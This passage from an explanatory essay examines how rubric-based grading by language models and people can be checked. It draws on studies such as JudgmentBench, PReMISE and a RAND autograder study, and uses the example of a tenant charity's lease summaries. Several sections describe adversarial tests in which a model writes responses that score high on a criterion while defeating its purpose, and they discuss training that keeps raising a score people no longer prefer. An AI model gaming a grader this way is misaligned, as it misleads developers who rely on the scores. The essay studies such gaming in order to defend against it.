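Even written descriptions of each level don't fully determine the score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping each level's description. After being converted back to the original scale, the scores still differed from the originals by more than scores normally vary between repeated gradings, so the graders were evidently responding to the numbers as well as the descriptions.

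### Which criteria graders disagree on

Graders agree most about criteria that a single fact can settle. Zhu gave Claude Haiku 4.5 checklists of ten specific scientific claims, and it was wrong on only 4.7% of its verdicts. Nearly all its mistakes were lenient. It gave credit for 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and missed 0.1% of the claims an answer did contain. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so rewriting a few lines might have removed many of them.

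Graders disagree more about criteria that call for interpretation. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research assistants against the ResearcherBench criteria. The two graders disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall, 27.9% of those about critical analysis, and 14% to 15% of those about depth or about listing the right items.

The CHARM-100 test set includes conversations designed to detect a halo effect, where a grader's overall impression influences its scores on individual criteria. For example, some responses are false but sound natural. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. For satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, it matched the label exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one step. The gap is partly because an exact match is harder on a scale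 with several levels than on a yes-or-no question. Gemini also identified only 14% of the responses that were too long, which matters when training tends to make answers longer.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise finds that people and models agree closely on factual items and diverge on those that depend on the user's situation. On health questions, the models tended to overlook whether the person could afford the treatment, could get to it, or needed reassurance. The criteria that are easiest to grade reliably may therefore not be the ones that matter most to the person asking.

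### The same item, graded more or less strictly

Two graders can see the same facts in a response and still score it differently on the same criterion. In the study of students' proofs, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on 86.7% of marks for solution quality, while the model agreed with the graduates on 67.3%. When the assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The model often found real errors but marked them more harshly, probably because the rubric left graders to decide whether an error was "major" or "minor".

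*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a more extreme case from the Thai bar exam. A candidate reached the right conclusion and reasoned from the relevant law, Section 1023/1, but didn't give its number. Two examiners treated the omission as a small flaw and gave the answer 7 and 8. A third gave it 1. Three models all noticed the missing number and gave marks below 7, but closer to the two lenient examiners' marks than to the third's. The written marking rules allowed both the lenient and the harsh reading.

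Graders can differ greatly in strictness across a whole benchmark. On ResearcherBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's research assistant 0.620, while Gemini 3 Flash gave the same reports 0.771 on the same criteria. Both graders ranked the three assistants in the same order, so the difference in strictness affected the scores but not the ranking. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers as right or wrong and found that switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. More detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 points. The choice of grader also affects training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used the same rubrics throughout and got HealthBench scores from 0.296 to 0.339 by changing only the grader that supplied the reward.

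More precise wording can settle some of these differences. The bar examiners could add a rule that an answer without the section number loses two marks. But they would have to decide how serious the omission is, which the original criterion didn't specify. Someone who says the criteria define quality therefore has to say whose reading of them counts, since the candidate's answer was worth both 1 and 8 under the same written rules.

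## What a rubric can be checked against

Even if the Thai bar examiners had all given the candidate a 7, their agreement wouldn't show that the answer was fairly good legal work. Showing that a rubric score correlates with quality requires comparing it with some other measure of quality, which people can also dispute.

### The circle

A housing charity that wants to test the lease rubric might ask three lawyers which summaries are best. Their choices will reflect a view of what a summary is for, perhaps that it should protect the tenant in a dispute. Tenants might prefer the summary that is easiest to skim. The rubric reflects its author's view that the notice period is worth as much as five minor facts. If the lawyers' choices conflict with the rubric's scores, that doesn't show which is wrong. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each method of evaluation is a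 definition of quality, so it can't also be the standard for judging rival definitions.

The charity can still check its rubric without a neutral standard if it has several standards with different faults. Lawyers may favour long summaries, and the number of tenants who give notice on time may depend partly on their landlords. But a lawyer's preference for length wouldn't make tenants give notice on time. If lawyers prefer the higher-scoring summaries and more tenants give notice on time after reading them, a fault in one of the measures is less likely to explain the result.

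### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest evidence to collect is experts' overall judgment. Experts who haven't seen the rubric choose between responses, and the evaluator counts how often the rubric gives the chosen response more points. Frequent agreement shows that the rubric predicts those experts' preferences among similar responses, but not that the experts are right. Disagreement among experts also limits how often any rubric can match their choices. GDPval's professionals agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

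Real-world outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the response, but they often have causes besides its quality. Yang and colleagues consider testing whether a method can identify which of two legal briefs the winning side filed. A weak brief can win when the law and the facts favour its side, so a method that picked the winners might be detecting strong cases instead of good briefs.

Random assignment would solve this problem for lease summaries. If the charity gives each tenant a summary from one of two chatbots at random, the two groups should have similar leases and landlords, so any difference in how many give notice correctly must come from the summaries or from chance. But the charity would need about 680 tenants per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to decide that giving notice correctly is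 the outcome that matters, and a tenant who mainly wanted to know about pets might disagree.

Researchers can also deliberately create responses that differ in quality, for example by having a chatbot summarise a lease with two pages missing. They then know which response should score higher before any judge sees it. This replaces the judge's view of quality with that of whoever designed the difference. Hardly anyone would dispute that missing pages make a summary worse, but it is more debatable whether an instruction to write with less "nuance" makes a response worse.

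Finally, someone can test a rubric by trying to write a response that scores high but violates a criterion's purpose, much as Sadler proposed. If they succeed, the rubric or its grader has a loophole, though it may never affect the scores of ordinary responses.

### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues used constructed quality to compare rubrics with pairwise comparison. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Former lawyers at large firms wrote the tasks, which include analysing a court's order and drafting a checklist for closing a deal. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

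Claude Opus 4.6 then did every task at three levels of quality. The team instructed it to produce work that was excellent, good or intermediate in six respects at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They generated 50 versions at each level. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several methods of varying the quality and judged that this one produced differences that realistically resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

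The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one piece of work from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
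| Win rate: how often a single comparison favoured the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Guessing would give a rank correlation of 0 and a win rate of 0.5, so the lawyers recovered the intended order much better by comparing, and comparing took less than half the time.

The rubrics did badly mainly because their criteria seldom distinguished between levels of work. When the team compared work from two levels on a single criterion, both received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Excellent work earned more points than intermediate work in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

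All eight language models tested as graders also recovered the order better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 0.890 with comparisons and 0.465 with rubrics. Penalties caused much of GPT-5.4's difficulty with rubrics. On average it awarded 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points to intermediate, good and excellent work, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, so the totals were nearly equal. Without the deductions, excellent work averaged more than intermediate work on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

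### Why one gap is six times the other

Pairwise comparison beat the rubrics by 0.758 in rank correlation but by only 0.127 in win rate. Most of the difference comes from pooling. The lawyers compared each pair of levels about 17 times per task. If each comparison independently favours the higher level with probability 0.669, the chance that a majority of the 17 do so is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, 0.669^{k}\; 0.331^{\,17-k} \approx 0.93$$

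With a probability of 0.542, the chance is only 0.64. Pooling turns a gap of 13 percentage points into one of 29. Rank correlation stretches the gap further, because it runs from −1 to 1 while the win rate runs from 0 to 1. With only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

This calculation is rough, because the team averaged rubric scores instead of counting votes and some tasks were harder than others, but it comes close to the actual results. The pooled comparisons put each pair of levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, and the average rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

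The 0.908 therefore describes a panel of lawyers and is a poor guide to any one of them. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66.2% of the time. The rank correlation is more relevant to choosing an evaluation method for a large benchmark, and the win rate to having one lawyer compare two documents once.

Pooling can't rescue a rubric whose criteria favour the weaker work, as Yang and colleagues point out.

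### What the intended order measured

The higher-level work was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Always choosing the longer document would have recovered the intended order better than the lawyers or any of the eight models did.

To find out how much length mattered, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons they had already made. Claude rewrote the lower-level work so that it was now longer than the excellent work, which stayed the same. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent work 70.3% of the time, but now preferred it only 43.7% of the time. Suppose that length helped the excellent work before as much as it hurt it afterwards. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else, then

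$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad\qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer work, since covering exceptions takes space. The extra words in the rewritten versions may also have added useful analysis. The follow-up collected only preferences, so it can't show whether the rubrics would have done better or worse than comparison once the excellent work no longer had the advantage of length.

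The rubrics were also at a disadvantage because Harvey's experts wrote them to assess the tasks, without knowing which six qualities the researchers would vary. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of those qualities, mostly completeness. Such rubrics give little credit for taking a clear position or handling ambiguity well. A defender of the rubrics could add that if the "intermediate" work contains every point the client needs, the rubric is right to score it as highly as the "excellent" work. The experiment can't refute this, because the researchers assumed that their intended order was the order of quality.

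Differences by lawyers' experience give some reason to doubt that assumption. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 74.6%. Both groups were small, but if the intended order were the same as the order of quality, we would expect the most experienced lawyers to agree with it most often.

Another limitation is that all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. When GPT-5.4 judged work with mixed levels of these qualities, comparison still did better than rubrics (0.58 to 0.45), but lawyers didn't judge that work. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that these rubrics missed differences that lawyers noticed, but weaker evidence that those differences were in quality.

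### Clinical rubrics that matched their authors

Rubrics did far better in a study of software that turns recordings of medical consultations into updates to the patient's record. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 encounters, 736 of them real. For each encounter, a clinician chose the best and worst of three to five versions of the note, then wrote a short rubric that a language model used to score them. On a 100-point scale, the note the clinician had chosen as best scored a median of 82.9 points higher than the one chosen as worst.

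Much of that gap comes from how the team selected the rubrics. It accepted a rubric only if the lowest of three scores for the best note was higher than the highest of three scores for the worst. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed and the study used 1,646. The 82.9-point gap therefore measures how well the accepted rubrics separated notes that the clinicians had already ranked. The evidence would be stronger if the clinicians ranked new notes that had not been used to write or select the rubrics.

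Even so, the result counts against the idea that experts can never write down the basis for their overall verdicts. In about half of the attempts, a clinician expressed a preference as criteria that a model could apply consistently, and the rubrics typically had only five criteria. Tacit knowledge may not explain all the failures, either. Sometimes the notes were so similar that one clinician described the task as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

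Two clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each encounter, and Shah and colleagues compared how the two rubrics ranked ten new notes from each of seven versions of the software. For the first four versions, the median agreement between the rankings (Kendall's tau) was between 0.47 and 0.57. Rubrics written by a language model agreed less well with the clinicians' rubrics at first, at 0.34 to 0.44.

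For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics at 0.42 to 0.46, at least as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43). A model's rubric cost about $0.02 and a clinician's about $29.50. But by then scores had clustered near the top, with medians around 95%, which makes any ranking less stable. Two rubrics can also agree when both omit the same fault. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, paid for the clinicians' work and employed or contracted several of the researchers.

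### RAND's autograders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested language models as automatic graders on four sets of responses that experts had already scored: school essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents carrying out a biology task, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. It measured how far each model's scores were from the experts', as a share of the scoring scale.

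Giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt generally worked best. On the essays, GPT-4o's average error was 0.119 with the whole rubric and 0.155 when the team broke the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. On the responses to harmful requests, the errors were 0.105 and 0.196. With the whole rubric, GPT-4.1's essay scores were also about 3 percentage points closer to the experts' scores than those of three administrative assistants were.

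This is good evidence that a model can apply a written standard much as experts do, but weak evidence about the standard itself, because the experts had also scored with rubrics. The essay rubric also describes overall levels from 1 to 6 instead of listing points to add up. Dev and colleagues' essay results therefore support an overall mark guided by a written description more than they support a checklist.

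### Whether a rubric helps to predict preferences

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics meant to apply to many prompts. It examines whether the criteria are well formed, whether different models apply them consistently, whether a model using them can predict which of two responses people preferred, and whether an attacker can exploit them. The paper compares its own method of producing rubrics with five others, and no method was best on every test.

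Their first rubrics came from asking a model how preferred responses differed from rejected ones. With those rubrics, graders picked the preferred response 65.0% of the time. The team then kept only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, and accuracy rose to 68.6%. This helped because some differences between responses don't predict which one is preferred. Many pairs differ in length, for example, but if the longer response is preferred only half the time, a criterion about length can't help graders pick the preferred one.

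The improvement mostly brought the rubrics level with those from the other methods, which scored between 67.5% and 68.7%. It was also measured against the team's own earlier rubrics, not against using no rubric, and on the smallest of the three graders the improved rubrics did worse than no rubric. A developer who reports that a grader with a rubric predicts 68.6% of preferences therefore also needs to report how many the same grader predicts without it.

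For the attack test, one model wrote responses meant to score high on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored them, and a third, which didn't see the scores, decided whether they violated that purpose. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0% after Roy and colleagues rewrote the criteria to close loopholes. Accuracy in predicting preferences barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed both the loopholes and the improvement. The attack success rates are approximate, because when people checked the third model's work, they confirmed only 72.7% of the violations it had reported.

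Agreement between graders also did not predict which rubrics had more loopholes. Rubrics from a method called Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement among the six methods, but attacks on them succeeded most often, 51.7% of the time. Rubrics from Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement, and attacks on them succeeded least often, 29.7% of the time.

### Checking models against models

Some developers validate a rubric without any human standard. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for emotional-support conversations, with criteria such as knowing when not to give advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main grader of 49 models and proposed new criteria for a later version of the rubric. Graders from other companies then scored a sample of the conversations. The researchers argue that people's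 ratings of such conversations are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, and cite agreement among the model graders as one reason to trust the rubric.

The graders agreed closely, but they may share a preference, such as one for gentle phrasing. When Huang and colleagues compared rubric scores with participants' own ratings of recorded conversations between people, the rank correlation was about 0.40, and only 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better. They acknowledge that their checks don't replace a trial in which people use the same rubric.

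The evidence is better for one criterion, holding back advice. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a 10-point scale, and telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score by 3.46 points. The score evidently depends on how much advice a model gives, but only people in distress can say whether they want less of it.

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of how misleading a check against other models can be. Its method keeps only the criteria that several graders apply consistently. On financial tasks whose reference labels also came from language models, this raised agreement with those labels from a kappa of 0.851 to 0.971. On legal tasks from JudgmentBench, whose labels came from people, it raised kappa from 0.604 to 0.743.

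Filtering helped in both cases, but a developer who saw only the 0.971 would be far too confident. On the financial tasks, the more consistently the graders applied a criterion, the more they tended to match the reference labels, with a correlation of 0.59. On the legal tasks, where people supplied the labels, the correlation was only 0.13. The graders were more lenient there too, marking between 55.6% and 62.9% of items as met, compared with 47.1% for people. Some of the contrast may come from the difference between finance and law, which Chen and colleagues didn't separate from the difference in who supplied the labels.

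### A procedure for testing a rubric

Before testing the lease rubric, the charity should write down what it will use the score for, stop changing the criteria, points and grader, and set aside leases and summaries that nobody used in writing the rubric. It can then run these tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. People check a sample of the grader's decisions, one criterion at a time. If the decisions are mostly right, the charity can say that higher-scoring summaries earn more of the points on the list. That is enough if the score only has to show compliance with a policy.
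2. Lawyers and tenants who haven't seen the rubric choose the better of two summaries. The charity checks how often the rubric predicts their choices, how often they agree with one another, and how well two simpler methods do: always picking the longer summary, and using the same grader without the rubric. If the rubric beats both, the charity can say that it helps to predict these people's preferences among summaries like these. If it doesn't beat the grader working alone, it may still help to explain a verdict, but the charity has no evidence that it improves one.
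3. Someone makes copies of good summaries with a known fault, such as the wrong notice period, and other copies that differ only in layout or padding. If the scores fall for the faults and stay steady for the layout, the charity can rely on the rubric to catch those faults. If padding raises the scores, the charity shouldn't use them to compare a brief chatbot with a wordy one.
4. The charity gives tenants summaries from two chatbots at random and counts how many then give notice correctly. If tenants do better with the higher-scoring chatbot, the charity has good reason to choose it for that purpose. One such trial can't show that the score would pick the better chatbot every time, so the charity would need to repeat it with other pairs before relying on the score alone.
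5. If a developer wants to train a model on the score, someone who didn't write the rubric first tries to produce bad summaries that score well. The developer then repeats the comparisons by lawyers and tenants at intervals during training, using the model's latest summaries. As long as people prefer those to the earlier ones, the developer has grounds to continue. If the score keeps rising after people stop preferring the new summaries, the developer should stop training on it, however well the rubric did on the other tests.
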